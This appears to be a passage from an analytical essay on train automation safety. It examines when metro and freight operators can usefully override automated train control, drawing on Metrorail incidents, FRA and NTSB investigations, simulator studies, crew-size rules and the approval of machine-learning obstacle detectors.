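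Metrorail extended automatic operation to the Green and Yellow lines in May 2025 and to the rest of the system in June. Commission members said trains on those two lines were running smoothly, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). The cause of the overruns was still not fully understood, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025). METRO Magazine reported Metrorail's statement that automatic operation had led to no safety issues or red-signal violations.

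Metrorail now bars automatic operation in bad weather (The GW Hatchet, *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation*, 2025), reversing the policy in force at Shady Grove.

Red-signal overruns continued, as the commission's analysis of the 42 cases would suggest. There were 11 in 2025, seven of them in yards, and nine in the first months of 2026, according to WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard* (2026). An earlier commission report counted 12 in 2025 and six in the first 98 days of 2026, and called the increase statistically significant. That seems wrong, because even if the underlying rate had not changed, at least six of those 18 overruns would fall in the 98-day period about one time in six.

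### When an override removes protection

The operators at Rosslyn in 2005 overrode the software by braking, which prevented two collisions. Other overrides let a train move without authorization from the equipment. In March 2025, two Metrorail operators who had no speed commands moved their trains towards trains ahead, according to WMSC's *Improper Vehicle Movement events* (2026).

An operator whose train has no speed command often cannot tell why, because a broken transmitter and a train around the next curve can produce the same display. Metrorail's rules therefore require a controller or supervisor to confirm that the track ahead is clear before an operator uses Stop and Proceed mode, which is now limited to 15 mph. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026), part of the commission's continuing compliance checks, examined seven uses of the mode over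 two days in June.

Cutting out protection altogether is riskier, because nothing on the train will then enforce even the 15 mph limit. Under Metrorail's rules, this is a last resort. The train must have a reserved stretch of track, passengers must get off, and the operator must not exceed 15 mph unless the controller authorises a higher speed.

On the night of 18 February 2026, four trains lost their speed commands one after another at Capitol South station, and controllers let the operators cut out automatic train protection. WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) found that the first controller's instructions met every requirement. For the next three trains, over the following half hour, the track was reserved, but nobody told the passengers to get off or told the operators to keep to 15 mph. The procedure may have seemed routine by then.

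Two days later, near West Falls Church, an operator driving a train with its protection cut out passed a red signal. The commission listed the failure to keep to 15 mph as a contributing factor. Its inspector also found contradictory rules on how controllers should reserve the track.

Slowing or stopping usually reduces risk even when the operator is mistaken about the danger, so railways can let operators do it on weak evidence. Railways still need to convince operators that they have this permission, which Metrorail failed to do in 1996. Station stops are a partial exception, because an operator who interrupts planned braking may make the stop less accurate.

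When the equipment blocks a train from moving, overriding it is safe only if somebody makes up for the missing evidence by checking that the track is clear and keeping the train slow enough to stop within the distance the driver can see.

Switching to manual mode with protection still on can make a train safer or less safe. It helps on icy rails if operators drive more slowly than the software would. But the train stops in a shorter distance because it is going slower, and software could apply the same speed limit, as long as the limit stays in force when a train slides past a platform. Manual mode can also switch off safeguards that people have forgotten depend on automatic operation, as Metrorail discovered at Woodley Park.

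## Can an engineer override automated throttle and brakes on a freight train in time?

A metro operator who doubts the software can usually make the train safer by braking. Braking is less certain to help on a long freight train, where the engineer may be driving two miles or more of cars whose brakes respond slowly. Badly judged braking can derail some of those cars.

### How long the brakes take

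A pipe full of compressed air runs the length of a freight train. To brake, the operator lets air out at the front, and a valve on each car responds to the falling pressure by applying that car's brakes. A burst pipe also applies the brakes, so the design fails safe. But the fall in pressure travels from car to car no faster than sound, about 1,100 feet per second in air, and much more slowly in ordinary braking.

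FRA's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1822* (2024) covers a Norfolk Southern train that derailed near Springfield, Ohio, in March 2023. The train had 210 cars and five locomotives, weighed 17,966 tons and was 13,470 feet long, about two and a half miles. Even at the speed of sound, a pressure change would take 12 seconds to travel the length of the train.

Suppose an operator brakes a train of this length from 40 mph, using only the valve at the front, and the pressure change travels at 500 feet per second. The change reaches the middle car after about 13 seconds and the last car after 27. If each car's brakes then build up evenly over 30 seconds, the train behaves roughly as if it ran unbraked for 28 seconds and then braked fully. Suppose also that full braking slows it by 0.25 m/s² on level track, about a fifth of the metro train's emergency rate. A 0.7 per cent descent,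 like the one near Springfield, reduces that deceleration by 0.07 m/s² and speeds the train up before the brakes take hold.

| | Level track | 0.7 per cent descent |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the brakes take hold | 500 m | 530 m |
| Distance while braking | 640 m | 1,090 m |
| Total | 1,140 m | 1,620 m |

On the descent, the train needs a mile to stop. These braking figures are illustrative, and locomotives in the middle of a train can shorten the braking delay by letting air out of the brake pipe there too. Still, an operator who first sees a lorry on a crossing half a mile away is very unlikely to stop the train before it reaches the lorry.

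In an emergency, the locomotive also sends a radio message to a device on the last car, which lets air out at the rear. This did not work at Granite Canyon, Wyoming, according to *Preliminary report issued by NTSB on accident*, published by SMART, the union of the two employees killed there. PTC was active at the time. The operator rightly applied the emergency brake, but the device at the rear did not, and the train kept accelerating to at least 56 mph.

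### How braking can derail a train

The couplings between freight cars have some free movement, called slack. NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Train Derailment* (2024) gives about 12 inches of travel for standard couplings and up to 30 inches for those with extra cushioning. When the front of the train slows first, the cars behind close up and push against it. The NTSB compares the train to a spring with a heavy weight on the end.

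Dynamic braking makes this more likely. It uses the locomotives' motors as generators, which the NTSB explains turn the train's energy into electric current that resistors release as heat. Only the locomotives brake, so the cars behind push up against them. That push can lift an empty car off the rail if it is caught between heavy ones, and it can force cars sideways on a curve.

The NTSB's report concerns a train that derailed on a 1.29 per cent descent near Anniston, Alabama, five days after the Springfield accident. The train had a block of 32 empty cars near the front and heavy container cars at the back, and two of the locomotives it was towing had the wrong type of coupler. Two locomotives and 37 cars left the rails.

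Releasing the brakes also requires care. FRA (2022) attributed another Norfolk Southern derailment, of 33 cars, to excessive slack action caused by how the operator handled the train. One contributing factor was a failure to let the air brakes release fully.

### What the software plans and what PTC checks

Trip Optimizer is an energy management system that GE developed and Wabtec now sells. It runs on thousands of main-line freight locomotives, according to *Coincidence—Or Not?*, a column in the trade magazine Railway Age. Such a system uses a description of the train and a map of the line's slopes and speed limits to plan a speed for each point on the route that saves fuel and limits the forces between cars. It then adjusts the throttle and dynamic brake to follow that plan.

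Automated control can look faulty to the operator when it is working well. Suppose a train is climbing towards a crest at 40 mph and the software cuts the power to save fuel, so the train goes over the top at 35 mph. If the far side descends at 0.7 per cent, gravity alone would restore the lost 5 mph in about 550 metres, ignoring resistance. An operator who sees the speed falling before the crest can't tell this from a fault without knowing the plan.

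Separately, PTC's onboard computer tracks the train's position and repeatedly predicts where it would stop if it braked now. When the predicted stop is too close to a limit, PTC warns the operator, then applies a penalty brake if the operator does not comply in time. Wreathall, Woods and colleagues (2007), in *Relative Risk of Workload Transitions in Positive Train Control*, list three core functions of PTC: enforcing speed limits, enforcing the limits of the train's authority to move, and protecting work zones.

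With both systems on, PTC applies the same limits whether a person or software is driving. If the software misses a speed restriction stored in PTC, PTC should brake the train. But both may brake too late if they rely on the same wrong train weight.

On a metro, the protection system makes most errors by the driving software harmless. PTC protects freight trains less completely because none of its core functions deals with the forces between cars, and a badly timed throttle or brake change can derail a train even at a legal speed. Preventing this depends on the driving software, for which the federal design guidance is optional, or on the operator noticing the software's error.

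### A takeover that went wrong

At 2:53 p.m. on the day of the Springfield derailment, the Trip Optimizer software was controlling the train at 40 mph, with moderate dynamic braking at the front. A 25 mph speed restriction was 3.2 miles ahead. The operator switched the software off and raised the dynamic brake from position 3 to position 8 over about a minute. Two minutes after the takeover, the train had slowed only to 38 mph when 28 cars derailed and the emergency brakes came on without anyone in the cab applying them.

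FRA simulated the accident and found that a wave of slack had run back through the train 30 to 50 seconds before the emergency braking. The wave squeezed the cars with a force of about 230,000 pounds and probably derailed an empty 48,000-pound car. The front of the train had started up a 0.6 per cent grade while cars behind were still descending a 0.7 per cent grade.

A qualified operator made an authorised override minutes before the speed restriction, but the train still derailed. FRA found that the operator had planned ahead, followed the railroad's rules and was not excessively fatigued. It attributed the derailment to dynamic braking combined with the way the railroad had assembled the train, and said the railroad's policy of preferring dynamic brakes had contributed.

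That does not prove the software would have done better. FRA reported no simulation with Trip Optimizer left in control and no software fault that the operator might have been correcting. Its report is also inconsistent about the two locomotives in the middle of the train, which kept pulling for about two minutes after the takeover in one passage but idled throughout in another. If they were still pulling, they would have pushed the middle of the train into the front as it braked.

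### Why the useful moment comes minutes earlier

The Springfield train shows how much an operator has to work out during a takeover. The operator must first recognise that the software's plan is wrong, which requires knowing what the software is about to do as well as what it is doing now. If the train is still pulling three miles before a speed restriction, the software may be late in slowing it, or may be about to let it coast.

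Disengaging the software is quick, but it leaves the operator responsible for every locomotive's setting. On a train with locomotives at the front and in the middle, the two groups may have different throttle or brake settings. An operator who changes only the front group can make the two groups work against each other.

The new setting then has to suit the whole train. A car on a 0.7 per cent descent, if it could roll freely, would gain nearly 3 mph in ten seconds on a car climbing at 0.6 per cent. The couplings have to absorb that difference. FRA estimated that the Springfield train's 82 cars with cushioned couplings gave it about 112 feet of free travel. If the rear were moving 1 mph faster than the front, closing that gap would take 76 seconds, so an operator can make a mistake and feel nothing wrong for more than a minute.

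At 40 mph, the operator near Springfield was nearly five minutes from the restriction. The next table shows how long an operator in that position could wait before starting to slow to 25 mph, at different constant rates of deceleration. It ignores the time braking force takes to build up.

| Rate of slowing | Distance needed | Time spent slowing | Longest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m/s² | 3.0 miles | 5.6 minutes | 16 seconds |
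| 0.05 m/s² | 1.2 miles | 2.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 0.10 m/s² | 0.6 miles | 1.1 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

The operator can wait three minutes and still meet the speed limit, but must then slow the train two and a half times as hard as an operator who started at once. That may be too hard for a badly arranged train. A metro operator can wait until the last moment at which full braking will stop the train, but a freight operator has to act earlier, while gentle braking is still enough. After that, the freight operator may have to choose between breaking the speed limit and risking a derailment.

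The operator may also need to plan for the end of a restriction. The operator cannot speed up until the last car is clear, and at 25 mph, a train as long as the one near Springfield takes about six minutes to pass a single point.

### Investigations with the systems switched on

On 18 March 2026, a Union Pacific train derailed near Richmond, Texas, with PTC and an energy management system both engaged. According to the NTSB, the train was about 10,295 feet long and weighed 14,470 tons, with 97 loaded and 50 empty cars. It was travelling at about 35 mph when the emergency brakes came on without any action by the crew. More than two dozen cars derailed and some leaked ethanol, according to *NTSB* (2026), a report by the Houston television station KPRC.

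The emergency braking may have been a result of the derailment rather than a software error, because emergency brakes also come on when a train breaks apart and its air pipe separates. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary findings in April. The case does show that a train can derail at a speed well within the ordinary range with both systems running.

*NTSB report on NS rear-end collision urges FRA to finish research* (Stephens, 2025) describes a Norfolk Southern rear-end collision on 2 March 2024. The NTSB found that the operator broke the rules on restricted speed, which is slow enough to stop by sight. The lack of PTC protection in that situation contributed to the collision. The operator was the main safeguard, with no automatic backup to correct the error.

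### Three operators in a simulator

FRA's *Human Error Analyses Associated with Locomotive Cab Automation* (2022) describes a study of operators using Trip Optimizer and PTC in FRA's full-size locomotive cab simulator in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Three professionals from two railroads drove the same simulated 17 miles in ten sessions of 25 to 30 minutes. They drove by hand first, then with one or both systems available. The busier runs added a work zone, a temporary speed limit and a level crossing where the train had to stop, and the dispatcher announced two of these by radio during the run.

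In the first of three kinds of error the researchers recorded, the software was driving but had no information on which of two tracks the train would take past a junction. Sebok's *Investigating Human-Automation Interaction and Human Error in the Locomotive Cab* shows the sequence of messages. The software displayed requests for track information, first ahead and then now, followed by a notice that manual control was needed and a countdown. When the countdown ended, the software gave up control. The operator, busy with radio communication, missed both the request and the change to manual.

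The train began to slow on the simulator's level track, but FRA's *Experimental Investigation of Automation-induced Human Error in the Locomotive Cab* notes that it would have sped up on a descent. On a 0.7 per cent slope, an idling train would gain about 9 mph in a minute if nothing resisted it. When the software lacked information, it handed over a moving train to someone who had not confirmed taking charge of it, which is the reverse of what the closed-loop principle requires. PTC could have caught any resulting overspeed, but it was not in use.

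In the second error, an operator misjudged a long descent and ran 370 feet past the crossing, although the display showed the slope and the conductor had reminded the operator about the stop. In the third, an operator misunderstood a speed restriction and averaged 58.4 mph over 1.2 miles where the limit was 45 mph, reaching 63.3 mph. Nothing on the display prompted the operator to recheck the restriction. This error happened on one of the easier runs, which doesn't fit well with the idea that errors come mainly from having too much to do.

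The operator made both of those errors while driving by hand with PTC off, and FRA concluded that PTC would have prevented the speeding. Only the missed handover is evidence about how an operator supervises software, and in that case the software gave no wrong throttle or brake command. As in the MIT experiments, nobody tested whether an operator would notice a wrong command.

One failure in four attempts to stop at the crossing is too little data to estimate a failure rate, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. The researchers' fault-tree model gave an estimate of 3.4 per cent, but four attempts are too few to support or refute it. The sessions were not a controlled experiment, and the team could not find an operator with long experience of both systems. The study is best taken as a demonstration that professionals can make such errors.

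FRA planned a larger experiment with up to 24 two-person crews. A dispatcher would call just as the automation display changed, while cameras tracked the operator's gaze. FRA also wanted to measure how often crews noticed wrong data in the software, which would come much closer to testing an override. In 2022, FRA's summary of the first study still listed handover timing as a subject for future research.

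### When the operator's job changes

The missed handover is what Wreathall and colleagues call a workmode transition, in which the operator has to start working in a different way. They distinguish this from a workload transition, in which the operator suddenly has more to do. A handover from driving software may be both, because an operator who was checking a plan must now know the train's speed and slack and the track's slope well enough to control the train.

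PTC can cause such a transition even when it is working properly. Its braking predictions may be more cautious than an experienced operator's habits, so the operator has to brake earlier than usual to avoid a penalty stop. Over time, some operators may wait for the warning before they brake. Wreathall and colleagues point out that this removes the second safeguard, because a single PTC failure then eliminates both the warning they wait for and the automatic stop.

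They judged that normal running is most dangerous when a train leaves PTC territory, because the crew may forget that the protection has ended or may have lost the habit of remembering speed limits. The only equipment failure scenario they rated as high risk was one in which the crew switches off a faulty onboard unit and later forgets having done so. The missed cut-out switch at Addison Road was much the same error on a metro.

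Wreathall and colleagues expected all these risks to be much smaller than the accident risks of running without PTC. Their ratings were expert judgements about systems that railroads had mostly not yet installed, but the comparison still seems right. The simulator operator who drove at 63 mph in a 45 mph zone made the kind of error that PTC is designed to prevent.

### Would a second person catch more?

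Most US freight trains carry a conductor as well as an operator. The conductor keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In April 2024 FRA issued a rule that generally requires at least two crew members. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* on 11 August 2026. The rule still allows one-person crews in several cases. To use one, the largest railroads must convince FRA that one person would be at least as safe as two. Smaller railroads can continue some existing one-person operations, or start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, if they give notice and meet conditions that include an alerter in the cab.

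The railroads argued that FRA had no data showing one-person crews to be less safe. FRA had said much the same in 2019, when it withdrew an earlier proposal. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reports that a study the railroads' association commissioned from the consultants Oliver Wyman found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer. NTU's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, from a taxpayers' group that backed the railroads, says that one-person crews have been operating safely.

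FRA based its case partly on longer trains and on the rate of accidents caused by human factors, which rose by more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022. The rise in accidents is weak support, because most trains in those years already had two people aboard. FRA also cited research on how crews share mental work, PTC outages and malfunctions, and thousands of public comments. One former operator described a conductor who ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn a child off the track after the child did not respond to the horn and bell.

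The unions see the second crew member as a check on the first. BLET, which represents locomotive engineers, stresses that a conductor can spot and correct errors and can take over some duties if the engineer is tired or ill. It wants Congress to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor on each train, because the present rule mainly protects crew size.

The court ruled that FRA had acted reasonably on the evidence it had, and that a safety agency need not wait for enough crashes to achieve statistical certainty. It did not find that two people are safer. The dissenting judge thought that FRA had not properly explained its change of position since 2019 or considered the cost properly. The railroad associations said in August that they were considering their options.

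Much of the evidence for a second crew member concerns work other than overriding software, such as setting hand brakes, clearing a blocked crossing or helping firefighters. A conductor's ability to catch a wrong throttle setting depends on what they can see. If an operator misses a quarter of faults and the conductor catches half of those, an eighth of all faults get through. A conductor who can't see the software's display will catch far fewer. *Human Error Potential in Human Automation Interaction* (Sebok, 2020) recommended a duplicate display at the conductor's seat for this reason. A conductor could also help by handling the radio, since the operator who missed the handover was occupied with a radio exchange.

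The simulator study offers one small piece of counterevidence, because the operator who overran the crossing did so after a reminder from the conductor. A reminder to stop is little use if neither person realises how early the braking has to begin. As the Eleventh Circuit read the rule, it also does not require the second crew member to ride in the controlling cab, so the conductor may not be there to give a reminder.

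## What can strengthen the operator's check, or take its place?

A second crew member helps only by noticing something the operator has missed, early enough to act on it. Similarly, equipment and training help when they give the operator more time, information the operator lacks, or evidence that does not depend on the failed equipment, but some of the most common remedies do none of these.

### What an alerter shows

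An alerter is a cab device that brakes the train if the operator does not respond at intervals. Under the US rule, reproduced by FindLaw, the operator resets the alerter's timer by pressing a button or moving certain controls, such as the throttle, brakes, horn or bell. If the timer runs out, an alarm sounds, and if the operator still does nothing, the train brakes.

The timer runs for 2,400 seconds divided by the track speed in miles per hour, give or take 10 seconds. That is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 60 seconds at 40 mph, so a train running at track speed covers about two-thirds of a mile before the alarm in either case. The metro operator in the earlier example had four seconds to override the software. An alerter makes it more likely that the operator is awake when danger appears, but it doesn't give the operator more time to respond or any information about the track.

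Even an alerter's protection depends on what restarts its timer. On 17 August 2014, two Union Pacific freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, at 2:28 a.m., killing both crew members on the southbound train. NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* concluded that the two had fallen asleep and that an automatic horn sequencer, which sounds the horn repeatedly without further action by the operator, had prevented the alerter from working as intended. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the NTSB's acting chairman said that alerters had treated automated events "as if they had been human inputs". Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* later gave federal inspectors guidance on requiring a manual reset.

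A manual reset shows that someone pressed a button, which people can do without thinking. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) describes Italian research into an operator who acknowledged a warning and still missed a stop signal. Many experienced operators in that research kept a finger on the button, ready to silence the alert, and pressed it without looking at the display.

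Ozdemir's team looked for similar behaviour in a US freight simulator and did not find it. They asked operators to press a button whenever they heard an unfamiliar tone. The eight operators in the analysis responded to 59 of the 68 planned tones within 15 seconds, taking 3.2 seconds on average. They also pressed the button more than 60 times in response to other sounds. The sample was small and the operators had no reason to hurry, but the result suggests that another alarm may not solve the four-second problem, since an average response of 3.2 seconds would leave less than a second to decide what to do.

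Cameras could in principle show where an operator is looking. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, tested a fixed camera on nine passenger-train operators during long, dull simulator runs. Five of them also wore eye-tracking glasses. The camera's pupil tracking was poor for more than half of every operator's session. It tended to lose the face when operators shifted in their seats or stood up, which they did more as they tired. The glasses lost one operator's pupils for five minutes. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system could reliably assess an operator from minute to minute. A better camera might reliably track where operators look, but a person can look straight at a speed display without realising that the speed is wrong.

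### Showing what the software believes and intends

A display can give the operator more time to intervene by showing the software's next action in advance. If the display marks the planned braking point, the operator knows as soon as the train passes it without braking, and doesn't have to wait to see whether the software is just late. If the display shows no planned braking before a station where the train must stop, the operator may notice the problem much sooner.

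It also helps to show the operator the data the software is using, such as the train's weight, the route through the next junction and the speed limit beyond it. The operator can compare these with the paperwork or a dispatcher's message, but can't check them without another source. Near Fort Totten, such a display would have shown clear track, because the software had not received any data showing the stopped train.

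Cowen, Haaren and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious display, the Automation Awareness Assistant, in *User-Centered Design for Railroad Automation*. Their report for the Federal Railroad Administration covers the first phase of the work, which ended in February 2023. They argue that freight operators have to piece together the state of the automation from several screens. When energy management software changes to manual mode, for instance, the right response depends on whether the operator missed a prompt, the train strayed too far from the software's plan, or something failed.

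The assistant would monitor the train's speed, brakes and make-up, along with the signals, the track, the data network and the automation itself. It would compare them with a model of how the trip should be going, based on the train's location, its schedule and nearby traffic. It would treat a large enough difference as a possible fault, try to identify the cause and suggest an action. It might suggest correcting a wrong speed limit in the software and continuing or, if the failure is serious, switching off the automation or stopping the train.

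The designers must decide how large a difference should trigger a warning. A more sensitive setting misses fewer failures but produces more false alarms. Suppose the assistant gives one false alarm every 100 hours, and unsafe failures occur once in a million hours, as in the earlier safety-case example. An operator who drives 1,000 hours a year for 30 years would get 300 false alarms and would probably never see an unsafe failure. The assistant would also catch lesser faults, which might maintain operators' trust in it, but operators would still have little reason to expect that any particular alarm signaled an unsafe failure.

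Identifying the cause takes time too. Cowen and colleagues outline three search strategies and recommend two of them only when time is not a factor. The third starts with the measurements most closely tied to the automation. It may be fast, but its accuracy depends on whether the designers chose the right measurements. The assistant therefore looks better suited to a freight train several minutes from a speed restriction than to a metro train with four seconds left.

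Little evaluation has been published. The 2026 report describes a concept but no trial of it. The Federal Railroad Administration's earlier summary of both phases, *An Automation Awareness Assistant for Automated Train Operations* (2024), says the team "successfully tested" a prototype in the agency's locomotive simulator, but it doesn't report the number of participants, response times, missed faults or false alarms. The test may show that the software runs, but it does not show that operators catch more failures with it.

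Cowen and colleagues also do not analyse faults that the assistant could share with the software it monitors. They note that a computer can easily compare expected and observed states, but only by assuming that the sensors work. If the assistant and the software use the same faulty speed sensor or wrong track map, their results will agree. The assistant could still catch some false data by checking it against other measurements or its own record of the trip.

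Cowen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for leaving the final decision to a person. They argue that inferring the cause of sensor readings is a problem of induction, which no computation can solve with certainty. That is true, but people cannot either. The argument shows that a diagnosis may be wrong, but not whether a person or a machine is more often right. When the evidence conflicts and there is no time to investigate, a simple rule that stops the train may be better than a diagnosis by either.

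### What practice can change

Practicing manual driving mostly helps after the operator has taken over. Failure drills are closer to the operator's task as a backstop, because they can shorten the time spent deciding.

The benefit of a faster response depends on how much time the operator has to start braking. With 300 metres of visibility on dry rails, the metro operator had 10.6 seconds at 60 km/h, 4 seconds at 80 and 1.4 seconds at 90. If drills cut the operator's response time from six seconds to three, they would prevent a collision at 80 km/h. At 60, the operator would have stopped in time without them. At 90, the operator would still brake too late to avoid a collision, but the impact would be less severe.

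Drills can also teach operators which evidence to trust. The Metrorail operator who passed a red signal near King Street had independent evidence of danger but followed the speed command in the cab. Repeated drills that pair a red signal with a permissive speed command could make stopping a habit. Stopping would require little of the operator, who would not have to diagnose the fault.

Cowen and colleagues recommend recurring practice with simulated critical events to counter complacency. Trains' *FRA study sees issues with locomotive cab automation* (2022) reports that the Federal Railroad Administration's small simulator study recommended more training for dispatchers and conductors as well as engineers. Neither recommendation includes a measurement of how long the benefit lasts. Operators also know to expect failures in a simulator, so drills may improve their skill more than they raise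 their expectation of a failure on an ordinary shift.

### A second system that can brake

A second protection system helps most when it can brake the train without human action. The NTSB found that working positive train control would have prevented the Hoxie collision, and the system could have braked the train without waking the crew.

The second system does not have to be perfect to outperform a person. Suppose one in ten of the first system's unsafe failures also disables the second, because the two share a sensor or a data error. If the second system otherwise works, it catches 90 per cent of the failures. If that share falls to one in a hundred, it catches 99 per cent. The participants in the later MIT experiment caught 75 per cent of much simpler faults.

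Engineers can reduce that fraction by using different kinds of evidence. For example, rust on the rails can keep a track circuit from detecting a train without affecting a system that counts axles as they enter and leave the block.

A second system, such as positive train control, can also fail. Cowen and colleagues cite a NASA study of confidential close-call reports in which 68 per cent of respondents said positive train control had not worked as advertised. In some cases it had failed to enforce a stop. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figure is not a failure rate, but a railway needs to count these failures.

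Adding another brake channel also adds unnecessary stops. If two systems each wrongly stop a train once in 10,000 hours, for unrelated reasons, together they do so about once in 5,000 hours. The stop itself is safe, but somebody then has to restart the train, perhaps under a manual procedure with less protection, and Metrorail's records show how often people make mistakes at that stage.

### When nobody is in the cab

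Unattended metros have no operator aboard as a backstop, so railways have to handle each part of the operator's job another way.

| Operator's job | Usual arrangement on an unattended metro | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Catching wrong commands | The protection system has to be safe without a person | An undetected unsafe failure meets no further check in the cab |
| Watching the track | Tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform doors keep people and objects away; some lines add sensors | Something may get past the barriers |
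| Checking the doors | Door sensors and interlocks prevent departure | A sensor may miss a thin trapped object |
| Restarting a failed train | Remote staff restart it, or send someone to drive it | Help may take a long time to reach a tunnel |

Physical barriers largely replace the human lookout. Platform doors stop people from falling in front of a train, which is better than trying to detect them after they have fallen. Some lines without such doors use sensors that stop trains when something enters the track at a station. Many driverless trains also have a bar at the front that triggers the emergency brake when it hits an object. The bar can't prevent a collision, but it limits the damage and may prevent a derailment.

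Remote staff cannot replace an attentive lookout in the cab. A supervisor who divides attention equally among ten trains has a one-in-ten chance of watching the right one when a danger appears. A train at 80 km/h travels 11 metres during a half-second video delay. Automatic alerts can direct the supervisor to the right screen, but only for problems that equipment has already detected. Remote staff are better suited to talking to passengers, restarting equipment and organising a rescue, because they have more time once the train has stopped.

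Julia Lo and colleagues surveyed 519 people in Europe for the *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*. Acceptance was strong for trains with staff aboard, including driverless ones, but significantly lower for fully unattended trains. Respondents worried about safety, reliability, cyberattacks and the absence of staff. The researchers consider robust remote assistance essential to public trust.

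Washington's Metrorail may have to answer these questions on the Red Line, where the Shady Grove and Fort Totten collisions happened. McMurray (2026) reports in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* that officials have advanced a plan that could let computers fully control the line. Los Angeles is planning a fully automated line, and Honolulu already has one. The Washington and Los Angeles projects would take years and still face financial and technical obstacles.

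Platform doors on the Red Line would not have prevented the Fort Totten collision. They also would not have protected the trains near Rosslyn in 2005, where two operators saw the train ahead and braked in time. Operators are an unreliable check, but before removing them, Metrorail would need train detection good enough to make such rescues unnecessary.

Judging whether the exchange is worthwhile requires comparing accident rates by distance travelled or passengers carried, not just accident totals from unattended metros. The comparison must also separate the effect of removing the operator from that of the platform doors, which would prevent falls on a staffed line too.

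### Why open lines are harder

McMurray quotes Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that favours transit automation, who argues that road vehicles should be much harder to automate than trains on fixed rails. This is clearly right for steering, but trains have a less clear advantage in dealing with obstacles, because a car can swerve and, on dry roads, can stop from 60 mph in well under 100 metres.

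Metros deal with their long stopping distances by keeping obstacles off the track. Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues (2023), in *When Something Is in the Way*, point out that this is much less feasible on long-distance lines, since more of a metro's route runs above or below street level. A main line may have hundreds of kilometres of open track, with level crossings along it and farm animals and trees beside it. Fences reduce the danger, but a lorry can still break down on a crossing.

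A driverless train on such a line therefore needs to detect distant obstacles itself. The passenger train in the earlier example, travelling at 160 km/h, needed 1,140 metres to stop. A detector with a range of 500 metres could reduce the speed at which that train hit a stationary object, but could not prevent the collision. A longer range would not help around a curve, where the railway would need sensors beside the track or a slower train.

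### Approving a detector by comparison with people

Developers usually build these detectors with machine learning, training software on large numbers of example images instead of writing a rule for every kind of obstacle. They then have to show a regulator that the detector is safe enough. European railway law allows three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly.

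Tagiew and Balaji propose using the human operator as the reference system. The law requires a reference system to have an acceptable safety record, to be good enough for approval today, and to have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions to the system being assessed. Tagiew and Balaji argue that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to the human eye for a fairly direct comparison. A detector with a different kind of sensor would need another reference system or another of the legal routes, though they think human performance would still have to be measured.

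A developer would break the operator's work into functions, such as detecting an object and deciding whether it is an obstacle, and test the detector on each. The developer could measure the fraction of obstacles missed, the distance at detection or the reaction time. No single measure is enough. Detection distance means little when someone steps out just ahead of the train, and the average reaction time can be fast despite a few complete misses.

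The comparison is attractive because it gives developers a target they can test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Thousands of video frames of the same person would not count as thousands of encounters. A target of one failure per billion hours, which European law uses for some technical functions, would take far too long to test directly.

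The European Union's AI Act does not replace this process. As adopted in 2024, it lists the railway interoperability directive among the laws whose safety components can count as high-risk AI. But its main requirements for high-risk AI, which cover matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, do not apply directly to products under that directive. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when writing new railway rules. Under the Act's original design, a developer therefore seeks approval for a learned obstacle detector through railway law. Human oversight is an awkward requirement for a device meant to replace the person watching. On an unattended train, remote staff would presumably have to provide it.

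### Is the average operator the right bar?

The average operator's performance may be too low a standard for a detector. In the accident data that Tagiew and Balaji cite, operators could avoid only about 12 per cent of collisions across all conditions. Darkness, curves and people who step out too late account for much of this low rate, so the detector should be tested in the same situations as the operator. But if its camera can see in the dark, it should have to do better there than a person.

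Simulator results may instead overstate operators' performance, because the operators in the German experiments were expecting obstacles. Wasle and colleagues also showed simulator videos to people who were not train operators. These viewers typically reacted to small cubes in 4.0 seconds, compared with 5.1 for the professionals, probably because they had no train to drive. A standard based on people who only watch could therefore be stricter than one based on working operators.

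A more serious objection is that an average taken over many kinds of obstacle could conceal a detector's consistent failure on one kind. Suppose operators miss one obstacle in twenty roughly at random, while a detector misses one in twenty because it never recognises a person lying down. Their averages are equal, but with the detector, every train in the fleet would fail to brake for anyone lying on the track. A regulator should therefore set a minimum detection rate for each important kind of obstacle. The detector does have the advantage that once engineers find the gap, they can correct it on every train, whereas retraining one operator does nothing for the others.

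The comparison also leaves out any ability that nobody has listed as a function. Operators notice smoke, a damaged bridge or children playing near a fence, and they can slow down before there is an obstacle to detect. Tagiew and Balaji accept that a technical system would replace only a limited set of the operator's abilities. The railway has to provide for the other abilities separately or accept losing them.

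### When "nothing detected" has to mean "clear"

Comparing detectors with people does not resolve the conflict with the closed-loop principle. A detector may find no obstacle because the track is clear, because its lens is dirty, or because the object ahead is unlike anything in its training images. If the train keeps going in all three cases, it runs whenever no danger is detected, and the principle excludes that design.

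Engineers can deal with the dirty lens fairly easily. The software has the train's position, so it can check whether the camera detects known objects, such as signal posts, as they come into range. If the camera misses one, the train slows down. This verifies that the camera is working and pointing the right way, but not that the track between the posts is clear.

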